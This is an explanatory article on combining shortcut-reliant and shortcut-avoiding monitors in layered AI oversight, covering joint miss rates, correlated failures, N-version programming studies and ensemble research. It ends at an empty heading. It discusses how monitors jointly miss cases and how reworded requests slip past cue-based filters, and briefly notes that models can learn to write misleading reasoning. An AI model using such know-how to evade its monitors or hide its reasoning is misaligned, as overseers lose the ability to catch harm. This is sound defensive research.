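# Combining shortcut-reliant and shortcut-avoiding monitors in layered AI oversight

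## Monitors, shortcuts and how layers fail together

In AI oversight, a monitor is anything that reads an AI system's input, output, action or internal state and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. Companies that deploy large language models often run several monitors at once, expecting one to catch what another misses. Some monitors respond mainly to surface cues, such as words or phrases that tend to accompany harm, while developers train or build others to ignore those cues. The evidence on whether to combine the two kinds deliberately is indirect. It comes from software engineering, machine-learning classifiers and production safeguards that pair monitors for other reasons.

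A filter might treat the word "kill" as a sign of danger. It would usually be right, since people who want help with violence often use the word. But it would also flag a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process, and pass a threat that avoids the word. Adding a second filter with a longer list of violent words would change little, because the pair would still flag the programmer and pass a threat in bland language. A language model asked what the person wants would probably clear the programmer, though it takes more compute to run and makes mistakes of its own. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a student asks how not to bomb a test at school. The example comes from XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether safety filters wrongly flag harmless prompts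 with alarming words in them.

### Four kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a rule layer, a set of hand-written text patterns that blocks or allows prompts and actions without a learned model. It might refuse every prompt that contains a listed phrase, or stop an AI agent (a system that acts on a computer as well as writing text) from running a command that deletes files. Rule layers use almost no compute, and anyone who reads the rules can see that they depend entirely on surface text.

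A guard model is a language model that developers fine-tune, or train further on labelled examples, to classify prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. Llama Guard and WildGuard are well-known examples. Islam and colleagues built another, LR-Guard, on a Llama model with eight billion parameters. It returns a label and the phrases that make a prompt unsafe. Guard models learn their cues from the training examples, and those cues can work poorly on other data. LR-Guard trained on one dataset, WildGuardMix, scored 88.9 on test prompts from that dataset and 69.3 on prompts from another, ToxicChat. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were right and have a maximum of 100. A version trained on ToxicChat scored 83.7 on that dataset, so a model of that size can do better on those prompts.

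A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes monitoring a model's internal computation as an efficient way to detect deception but says current methods are not robust or reliable enough.

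A judge is a language model prompted, without special training, to give a verdict on a text or a proposed action. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes judges that grade benchmarks, filter training data, supply the reward signal for training and watch deployed systems. Some judges read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This can expose flaws that the answer alone would hide, but a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to write misleading reasoning.

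A rule layer always relies on surface cues, while other kinds of monitor may or may not. A probe may respond to a topic word, for example, and a judge to a polite tone. Experiments have found both guard models and probes relying on such cues.

### What counts as a shortcut

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define shortcuts by splitting a model's input into core features and spurious features. Given the core features, a spurious feature and the label are dependent in the training data but independent in deployment, so the spurious feature adds information about the label only in training. A shortcut is a spurious feature in this sense, and shortcut learning means relying on it.

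In the "kill" example, the core features are whatever the rest of the prompt reveals about the person's purpose. If the training data came from reports of abuse, the word raises the odds of harm even given the rest of the prompt, because short or vague prompts leave the purpose in doubt. On a programming help site, the word adds nothing once the rest of the prompt makes clear that the person wants to kill a process. So a feature is a shortcut only relative to the setting where a monitor learned and the setting where it works, and the same word list may work well for one operator and badly for another. The definition also assumes that the core features leave some labels in doubt during training, since otherwise no cue could add anything and there would be no shortcut to learn.

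Tanaka and colleagues' own experiment has little to do with AI oversight, but it isolates the effect unusually well. The task was to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a numerical problem, using measured features of the problem. Both algorithms compare candidate solutions by rank alone, so stretching the scale of the values without changing their order does not affect how either algorithm behaves. A predictor that used only relevant information would therefore give the same answer before and after stretching. A predictor with all 59 features reached an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction explains) of 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A predictor restricted to features that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both.

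The fall from 0.85 to 0.23 exposes a shortcut because the right answers had not changed. LR-Guard's fall between datasets is weaker evidence of one, because WildGuardMix and ToxicChat may differ in the kinds of harm they contain and in what their annotators counted as harmful.

The figures of 0.85, 0.45 and 0.23 also show why someone would want both kinds of predictor. The shortcut-reliant one was far better on familiar cases but far worse on shifted ones, where the link between cue and label had changed. Anyone choosing between them by ordinary test results would have discarded the robust one. Another design in the same experiments, which replaced the values with their ranks, still had an R² of 0.66 under the stretching, but it came last of three designs on the ordinary test problems for every group of algorithms.

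Reliance on a shortcut is a matter of degree. The predictor with all features kept some skill after the stretching, so part of its accuracy came from relevant information. A tester can measure a monitor's reliance by changing the cue while keeping the meaning, such as replacing "kill a process" with "stop a process", and counting how often the verdict flips. A bare word list flips every time. A guard model's score may shift only slightly, which changes the verdict only for prompts near its threshold. A monitor is shortcut-reliant if its verdict depends largely on a shortcut, and shortcut-avoiding if its verdict does not change with a *known* shortcut. A shortcut-avoiding monitor may still rely on a cue that nobody thought to test.

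Avoiding shortcuts can also make predictions worse on ordinary problems. When Tanaka and colleagues added stretched problems to the training data, predictions on stretched test problems improved for every group of algorithms, but R² on ordinary problems fell by as much as 0.31.

### The case for layers

Engineers call the stacking of safeguards defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that if one fails the others still work. It compares this to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut the risk substantially although none is fully effective alone. One of its examples for AI is a model trained for safety with input filters, output filters and content monitors around it. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that developers were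 adopting the strategy to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails.

Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues published the most recent statement with official backing, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in July 2026. They drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including government safety institutes and the leading developers. They keep the defence-in-depth model but add societal resilience to the three existing groups of measures (risk assessment, development and control), because they argue that growing numbers of incidents show prevention alone to be insufficient. They also note that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and make it a research priority to verify that the supervising systems are trustworthy. When a company checks its models with its other models, the layers are hardly independent.

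*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses simple arithmetic to show how much layered safeguards depend on failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and harm requires all ten to fail, then independent failures lead to harm once in ten billion times. A single safeguard ten times as reliable as any of them would fail once in a hundred times. But if the ten safeguards always fail together, harm occurs one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. The paper connects this to psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

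One theoretical paper compares seven techniques for making models safe, such as training on human feedback, against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. It tentatively concludes that the techniques share many of those conditions. The paper has no failure counts and doesn't cover monitoring, so it gives a reason to suspect that monitors also fail together, but no estimate of how often. It recommends that research often favour a technique whose failures are uncorrelated with the rest over a more reliable one whose failures coincide with them. Applied to monitors, that would justify adding a rather weak monitor, provided it fails in different places from the others. One can calculate how weak the monitor can be and how different its failures must be.

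### The joint miss rate

Call a bad case that a monitor lets through a miss, and a good case that it flags a false alarm. The joint miss rate is the share of bad cases that every monitor in the stack misses. For two monitors with miss rates p₁ and p₂, it equals

p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

where φ is the error correlation, the ordinary correlation between the two monitors' error records on the same bad cases, scoring 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Gorbett and colleagues use this identity for two models that judge the same claims, and call the joint miss rate "false agreement", since both models accept the same falsehood.

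The covariance of two records is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If each record marks a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, the average of the product is the joint miss rate, and the averages are p₁ and p₂. The covariance also equals φ times the product of the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no record with rate p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Equating the two expressions for the covariance and rearranging gives the formula, which is exact and holds regardless of how the monitors work.

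Suppose two monitors each miss 15% of bad cases. If their errors are independent, φ is zero and the joint miss rate is 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%. At φ = 0.5 it is 0.0225 + 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 8.6%, and at φ = 1 it is 15%. Of the bad cases the first monitor misses, the second catches 85% at φ = 0, 42.5% at φ = 0.5 and none at φ = 1.

The joint miss rate can never exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, which is 15% in the example, because every case that both monitors miss is one that the better monitor misses. Gorbett and colleagues point out that two models with error rates of 10% and 5% can have a joint error rate anywhere from 0.5%, if their errors are independent, up to 5%. Monitors built to fail in opposite circumstances could in principle do better than independent ones. If the two monitors in the example never missed the same case, their joint miss rate would be zero and φ would be about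 −0.18.

Because of the ceiling, φ is easy to misread. It can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. Take one monitor that misses 5% of bad cases and another that misses 20%, and suppose the weaker one misses everything the stronger one does. Adding the weaker monitor then achieves nothing at all, and yet φ comes out at only 0.46. For two monitors that each miss 15%, the same φ of 0.46 would leave a joint miss rate of 8.1%, so either one would catch almost half of what the other missed. Gorbett and colleagues therefore divide φ by the largest value that the two miss rates permit,

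φ_max = (min(p₁, p₂) − p₁·p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

which gives 1 for the useless pair and 0.46 for the useful one. Anyone comparing correlations across pairs of monitors with different accuracies needs this correction, or needs to look at the joint miss rate itself.

The identity also limits Dung and Mai's advice. If the first monitor misses 15%, adding a second that misses 10% and has a correlation of 0.4 with the first gives a joint miss rate of 5.8%. Adding one that misses 30% and has a correlation of only 0.1 gives 6.1%. The second pairing is much more diverse but performs slightly worse, because the added monitor misses so much more on its own.

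One source of a positive φ is a shared cue, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 80% of bad cases are familiar and contain the cue, and 20% are shifted and lack it. Two shortcut-reliant monitors each miss 5% of the familiar cases and 55% of the shifted ones. A shortcut-avoiding monitor misses 15% of each group. All three monitors therefore miss 15% of bad cases overall. Suppose also, generously, that the monitors' errors are independent within each group.

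| Share of bad cases missed | Familiar (80%) | Shifted (20%) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shortcut-reliant monitor | 5% | 55% | 15% |
| One shortcut-avoiding monitor | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Two shortcut-reliant monitors, both miss | 0.25% | 30.25% | 6.25% |
| One of each kind, both miss | 0.75% | 8.25% | 2.25% |

The two shortcut-reliant monitors have a φ of about 0.31, although their errors are independent within each group of cases, because both do badly on the same fifth of the cases. The mixed pair has a φ of exactly zero. If the two shortcut-reliant monitors looked for the same word, and so missed the same shifted cases, their joint miss rate would rise to about 11%. On familiar cases alone, however, both monitors miss 0.75% of cases in the mixed pair and 0.25% in the shortcut-reliant pair, so an operator whose traffic never shifted would do better with two shortcut-reliant monitors.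 Errors can also coincide because some cases are hard for any monitor, whatever it reads.

With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the joint miss rate. Three monitors can be uncorrelated in every pair and still all fail together more often than they would if they were independent. Measuring the joint miss rate therefore requires counting the cases that all of them miss.

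### Older measures of diversity

Researchers studying classifier ensembles, which are groups of classifiers that vote, have developed several other measures of how differently two classifiers err. The disagreement measure is the share of cases on which exactly one of the two is wrong. Double fault is the share on which both are wrong, which equals the joint miss rate when calculated on bad cases. The Q statistic is (ad − bc) / (ad + bc), where a is the number of cases both get right, d is the number both get wrong, and b and c are the numbers that only the first and only the second get wrong. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero under independence. Kappa is the amount by which two classifiers' agreement exceeds what their individual rates would produce by chance, divided by the largest possible excess.

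These measures can give very different numbers for the same pair. If two monitors each miss 15% of bad cases and φ is 0.5, they disagree on 12.75% of bad cases and both miss 8.6% (the double fault), while their error records have a kappa of 0.5 and a Q of 0.89. For the useless pair with miss rates of 5% and 20%, Q is 1, because the stronger monitor misses nothing that the weaker one catches. A reader can learn little from "89% correlated" or "disagree on 13% of cases" without also knowing the measure and the miss rates.

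Ludmila Kuncheva and Christopher Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles and Their Relationship with the Ensemble Accuracy*, studied ten diversity measures, including Q, correlation, disagreement and double fault. They found proven links between diversity and accuracy in special cases, but their experiments left them doubtful that the measures help in building ensembles for real problems. Diversity predicts an ensemble's accuracy only imperfectly, partly because two poor monitors can disagree a great deal. As the identity above shows, a measure that excludes the individual error rates omits half of what determines the result.

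### Rules for combining verdicts

The joint miss rate is the miss rate of a stack under the any-alarm rule, where an alarm from a single monitor is enough to stop the case. A bad case then gets through only if every monitor misses it. The rule also increases false alarms, since a harmless case is stopped if any monitor flags it. Ten monitors that each flag 1% of harmless cases together flag about 9.6% of them if they do so independently, so the independence that makes joint misses rare also makes false alarms more common.

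A unanimous rule stops a case only if every monitor raises an alarm. False alarms become rare, but harm gets through if even one monitor misses it. The following figures are for two monitors that each miss 15% of bad cases and flag 5% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, φ = 0.5 | False alarms, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 15% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
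| Any alarm | 2.25% | 9.75% | 8.6% | 7.4% |
| Unanimous alarm | 27.75% | 0.25% | 21.4% | 2.6% |

When the monitors' errors are correlated, both rules perform more like a single monitor. Under the any-alarm rule, correlation increases misses and reduces false alarms, so the ideal partner for a monitor would miss different bad cases and flag the same harmless ones. If the word filter and the judge both flag the programmer with the frozen process, the stack has one false alarm instead of two.

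A weighted score multiplies each monitor's suspicion score by a weight, adds the results, and stops the case when the total passes a threshold. It uses more information than yes-or-no verdicts do. Two moderate suspicions can add up to an alarm that neither monitor would have raised alone, which reduces misses. A low score from one monitor can cancel a false alarm from another, but it can also cancel a true one. The result depends heavily on the weights, which developers usually fit to data. If the data contain only familiar cases, the shortcut-reliant monitor looks more accurate and will tend to get most of the weight.

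Tanaka and colleagues tested something close to this. A model given both the value-based and the rank-based features had an R² of at most 0.25 on stretched problems, compared with 0.66 for the rank-based features alone on algorithms that work purely by rank. Having the robust features available did not help, because nothing in training favored them. This was one model with two sets of inputs rather than a sum of two monitors' scores, but the hazard is the same. An any-alarm rule avoids it, because the shortcut-avoiding monitor's alarm stands whatever the other monitor's score is.

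A cascade can save a lot of time by having a fast monitor decide which cases go to a slower one. Islam and colleagues trained LR-Guard to imitate ARBITER, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before deciding. On the same hardware, handling one prompt at a time, ARBITER took 9.8 seconds per prompt and LR-Guard took half a second. If LR-Guard passed one prompt in ten to ARBITER, the average would be about 1.5 seconds per prompt.

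A cascade's errors depend on which cases the first monitor forwards. In one common arrangement, a cheap monitor clears most traffic and forwards only suspicious cases to an expensive monitor, which makes the final decision. This is the unanimous rule at a lower cost. The second monitor removes false alarms but can't catch the bad cases that the first one missed, because it never receives them. Lowering the first monitor's threshold so that it forwards anything slightly odd recovers some of those misses but costs more. In the other arrangement, the cheap monitor blocks cases it flags with high confidence and forwards everything else. This gives the same misses and false alarms as the any-alarm rule, and saves money only on the blocked cases, which are few in ordinary traffic.

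When a shortcut-reliant monitor comes first in the common arrangement, it lets through bad prompts that lack the cue, and the shortcut-avoiding monitor behind it never checks them. Separately, LR-Guard learned to imitate ARBITER's internal states and label probabilities, so a cascade of the two could share many errors, even though Islam and colleagues turned off the imitation of final labels for training examples that ARBITER got wrong.

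### Comparing stacks at the same false-alarm rate

Any monitor that gives a score can miss less if its operator lowers the threshold and accepts more false alarms. A claim that a second layer caught a further share of attacks therefore means little on its own. In the table above, the any-alarm stack with φ at 0.5 cuts misses from 15% to 8.6%, but it also flags 7.4% of harmless cases, up from 5% with one monitor. On a service with a million harmless prompts a day, it would wrongly stop about 24,000 more of them. If the operator had instead lowered the single monitor's threshold until it also flagged 7.4%, and it then missed 11%, the benefit of adding the second layer would be 2.4 percentage points rather than 6.4.

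A fair test sets the thresholds so that every stack has the same total false-alarm rate, then compares misses. The comparison should include a single monitor with a lower threshold and a stack of two monitors of the same kind. Without the same-kind stack, one cannot tell whether a mixed pair gains from the mixture or merely from having two members. Gorbett and colleagues took a similar precaution. Their models tended to answer yes to claims when asked in text, which inflated the errors they had in common. Before comparing those answers with probes, the researchers adjusted the threshold so that text and probe accepted claims equally often. Matching overall acceptance rates is a looser standard than matching false-alarm rates, but it removes the same distortion.

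Evaluators should count a mixed stack's misses separately on familiar and shifted cases, because a combined average depends on a guess about how often the shortcut cue will be missing. Harmless traffic also shifts, so a stack tuned to flag 5% of ordinary conversation may flag many times that share on a forum where programmers discuss killing processes.

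## Independently written programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers tested whether separately built safeguards fail independently decades before anyone layered AI monitors. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer, so a bug in one version does no harm if most versions still answer correctly. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

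Some supporters argued from sums like this that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and that testers could accept an output as correct wherever two versions agreed. By the mid-1980s engineers were using independently written programs in real systems. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and a large enough disagreement between them disconnected the system. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and a disagreement turned the lights red.

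### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a small missile-defence problem. Each program read simulated radar points, checked fifteen geometric conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same bugs from all of them. All 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already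 been through several million tests.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. At those rates, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

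Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than the total suggests. Two Irvine programs failed on all 71 inputs that one Virginia program failed on. Another Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and an Irvine program failed on 936. They would have shared about two failures by chance, but they shared 325. The students at the two universities did not know each other, so copying cannot explain the overlap.

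A few of the shared failures came from the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Other programs failed together because of seemingly unrelated bugs in different parts of the code. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes these bugs and offers a model of why the failures coincide.

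Voting still helped a great deal. The average group of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about one. Reliability also varied widely, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

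### The dispute

Avizienis and three former students objected to the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics said that the programs came from a casual classroom process without proper rules for communication or testing, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also said that their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had found hardly any identical faults, with one matching pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

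The complaint about quality is weak, because the 27 programs failed on an average of only 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. Knight and Leveson grant, however, that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The complaint about size is stronger, but it also applies to the UCLA experiment, whose programs were short too. Knight and Leveson had already limited their conclusion to the problem they studied.

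Counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because two programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. The UCLA team had not published a test of how often its programs failed on the same input. A later NASA project ran such a test on 20 programs from four universities, using 921,000 inputs. The project used a development process similar to UCLA's, included one of the critics, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Likewise, showing that two AI monitors use different cues or architectures is no substitute for counting the cases that both miss.

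### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

AI has made extra versions easy to produce, and two groups repeated this work in 2026. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original missile-defence specification to AI coding agents, using 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200-test screen. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting again reduced failures. The average group of three failed 131 times, compared with 387 for the average single program, and about two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed.

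Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought their specification was sound and blamed none of the shared faults on it. If the newer diagnosis also holds for the human-written programs, some of the overlap in the original experiment came from the specification, which every student had read. AI monitors can likewise share errors that come from the written policy defining what counts as harmful.

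Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 224 programming-contest problems, twelve mostly small models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and combined the rest by voting. Average reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%.

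The single-model groups were still more reliable, at 0.94, even though they gained little from voting. Their programs must therefore have been better to begin with, averaging roughly 0.92 on their own. So a group of similar but strong members can beat a more varied but weaker one.

The choice of model affected the overlap in failures more than anything else. Using different programming languages reduced it slightly, and using different prompts barely reduced it, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. The overlap was also greater on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The average pair of programs shared failures at 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases.

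The chance level for these scores is calculated as if every test in a set were equally hard. If some tests are harder for every program, programs that have no mistake in common will still score above zero.

### When some inputs are harder for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had worked out this effect a year before the Knight–Leveson paper appeared. They imagine all the programs that teams might write for a specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it. Two teams working separately amount to two random draws from this population, so on any given input both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

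P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance. The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise programs fail together more often than independence predicts, however well the organisers separate the teams. Seeing one program fail suggests that the input is a hard one, which makes it more likely that the other program failed too.

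Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

The effect is much bigger when failures are rare. In another of their examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest input causes only one program in ten to fail. The average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. Two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, because the few failures all fall on the same 1% of inputs. A majority vote would need 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas the independence formula gives five.

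For AI monitors, θ is the difficulty of a case, meaning the chance that a monitor of a given kind misses it. The variance of θ serves as the error-correlation term in the formula for the joint miss rate. Two companies that build word filters independently can therefore expect to miss many of the same threats.

Adding programs can also make majority voting less reliable. If more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely, and Eckhardt and Lee construct a case in which seven programs do better than any larger number. An any-alarm rule avoids this problem because an extra monitor never increases the joint miss rate.

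### Two deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. In their model a manager makes the teams use different methods, A and B, such as different languages or testing routines. Each method has its own difficulty function, so that θA(x) is the chance that a program written with method A fails on input x. The chance that one program of each kind fails is

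P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike the variance, can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is the strongest theoretical argument for mixing two kinds of monitor. The formula also fits the any-alarm rule, since Littlewood and colleagues apply it to a reactor protection system in which either of two programs can order a shutdown.

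The joint failure rate of a mixed pair equals the average of the rates for two A's and two B's, minus half the average of (θA − θB)². A mixed pair therefore can't be the worst of the three, whatever the sign of the covariance. If two A's fail together as often as two B's, the mixed pair beats both, unless each input is as hard for one method as for the other. But if one method is much better than the other, two programs written with it may beat a mixed pair.

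Littlewood, who helped develop this theory, and his colleagues wrote in their review that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The covariance was positive in data from the Knight–Leveson programs. It was negative in an experiment with artificially planted errors, which they call contrived. They also warn that with three programs and a majority vote, using different methods can make matters worse.

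The outlook is better for combining checkers than for combining programs. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same equations to two ways of finding faults in railway signalling software. The results cover 27 students who read the code and another 36 who ran tests on it, looking for 16 faults planted in two programs. Four of the faults involved train subroutes, a part of the code that describes permitted movements over sections of track.

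| Average share of people who missed a fault | Reading code | Running tests |
|---|---|---|
| Subroute faults (4) | 70% | 29% |
| Other faults (12) | 33% | 55% |
| All faults | 43% | 48% |

Reading and testing had roughly opposite weaknesses, and the covariance between their miss rates was slightly negative. One reader and one tester would together miss 18.9% of the faults, compared with 24.4% for two readers and 30.6% for two testers. If the miss rates had been uncorrelated, the mixed pair would have missed 20.6%. The researchers calculated these figures from the miss rates for each fault, assuming that people work independently, and did not observe actual pairs. In one of the two programs the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair would still have missed fewer faults, 19.9% against 23.5% for two readers.

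*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the equation to an AI model that writes code and another that checks it. θA becomes the chance that the writer makes a certain kind of mistake, and θB the chance that the checker misses it. If both models were trained on much the same code, they would tend to make and miss the same mistakes, and the covariance would be positive. A developer can test for this by comparing how often the checker misses flaws the writer introduced with how often it misses flaws someone else planted. Ghanem argues that checkers of a different type, such as programs that follow fixed rules, can restore independence for the flaws they cover. The wider claim, that AI models with a common origin fail together across writing, defending and attacking software, is still a hypothesis.

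### A mixed pair of monitors

An invented example shows what the equation implies for shortcuts. Suppose a shortcut-reliant monitor misses 2% of bad cases that contain the cue and 40% of those that don't, while a shortcut-avoiding monitor misses 30% and 10%, respectively. Suppose also that all monitors fail independently within each type of case. The mixed pair then misses 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6%, of the cases with the cue and 0.40 × 0.10, or 4%, of those without. If half of the bad cases lack the cue, the pair misses 2.3% overall.

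| Share of bad cases without the cue | Mixed pair misses | Two avoiding monitors miss | Two reliant monitors miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| 90% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 14.4% |

When half of the bad cases lack the cue, the monitors miss 21% and 20% of cases on their own, so the mixed pair would miss 4.2% if their failures were independent. The negative covariance lowers that by 1.9 percentage points, to 2.3%. The mixed pair has the lowest miss rate when between about 4% and 74% of bad cases lack the cue. Two reliant monitors do better below that range, and two avoiding monitors do better above it. The covariance is still negative when 90% of cases lack the cue, but the reliant monitor then misses 36% of cases on its own and is too weak to be worth including. An argument for mixing based on negative covariance therefore also requires an estimate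 of how often the cue will be missing.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the avoiding monitor does worse when the cue is present. By definition, this monitor's verdict doesn't change with the cue, so the gap between 30% and 10% has to come from some other difference between the cases. The gap could arise if people who use alarming words write short, vague requests in which those words are most of the evidence, while people who avoid them have to spell out what they want. But it is at least as plausible that people who avoid alarming words are trying to get past a filter and disguise the rest of the request too, which would make cases without the cue harder for both monitors.

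In the next table, the reliant monitor stays the same and only the distribution of the avoiding monitor's misses changes. Half of the bad cases lack the cue, so in every row the avoiding monitor misses 20% overall and two reliant monitors miss 8.0%. The mixed pair beats two avoiding monitors when the share of cases without the cue is below the value in the last column.

| Avoiding monitor misses, with cue / without | Mixed pair misses | Two avoiding monitors miss | Mixed pair beats two avoiding monitors below |
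|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 10% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 74% |
| 20% / 20% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 47% |
| 10% / 30% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 21% |

When the avoiding monitor is equally good on both types of case, the covariance is zero and most of the benefit disappears. The mixed pair then beats two avoiding monitors only if the reliant monitor is more accurate overall than the avoiding one. In the earlier example, where each monitor misses 15% of bad cases, the avoiding monitor was equally good on both types, and two avoiding monitors would have both missed 2.25% of bad cases, the same as the mixed pair. The robust predictor in Tanaka and colleagues' experiment was also equally good on both types, but the stretching didn't change anything the predictor used. A person rewording a harmful request is unlikely to leave everything the avoiding monitor uses unchanged. When cases without the cue are harder for both monitors,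 as in the last row, the covariance is positive and the mixed pair does even worse.

Assuming independence within each type of case probably makes the unmixed pairs look better than they are. The railway data allow a rough check, because Littlewood and colleagues also did the calculation as if all faults of one type were equally hard to find. This lowered the estimate for two readers from 24.4% to 20.7%, and for two testers from 30.6% to 24.5%, but barely changed the estimate for the mixed pair. Faults of the same type differed in difficulty, and two people using the same method tended to miss the same ones. Two avoiding monitors may likewise share weaknesses unrelated to the cue, in which case the figures of 4.0% and 5.0% are too low.

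An operator can find the closest row of the table by sorting known bad cases according to whether they contain the cue, then counting the shortcut-avoiding monitor's misses in each group. The cases without the cue should be ones that people wrote to avoid it. Deleting the alarming words from old cases leaves the rest of each request as easy to recognise as before, so the test would make the monitor look better than it is.

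## Classifiers that pair a shortcut-using model with a robust one

*Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) directly tested combining a shortcut-using model with a robust one, though on image and text classifiers rather than monitors. Both models were trained for the same task. The standard model was trained in the ordinary way, so it could use any cue that predicted the label. The robust model's training or inputs were chosen to keep it from relying on cues that might stop predicting the label. The standard model was usually better on familiar data, and the robust model was usually better on shifted data.

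The experiments used 14 existing test sets of shifted data. One task is to name the kind of animal in a photo. The bears in the training data are black bears and sloth bears, while those in the shifted test are brown bears and polar bears. Another task is to classify land cover from satellite readings, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. The robust model for land cover did not receive the local climate data that the standard model used. For the animals, the robust model was a pretrained network with only its last layer trained on the task. For some of the other photo sets, it was CLIP, a general model that classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "photo of an apple" and needs no training on the task.

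In eleven of the 14 sets the shift was a natural one, such as a new place, species or style of picture.

| Average accuracy, natural shifts | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Both combined | 90.3% | 74.5% |

Kumar and colleagues built the combination without using shifted data, and it matched or beat the better of its two models on ten of the eleven shifted sets.

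### Calibration

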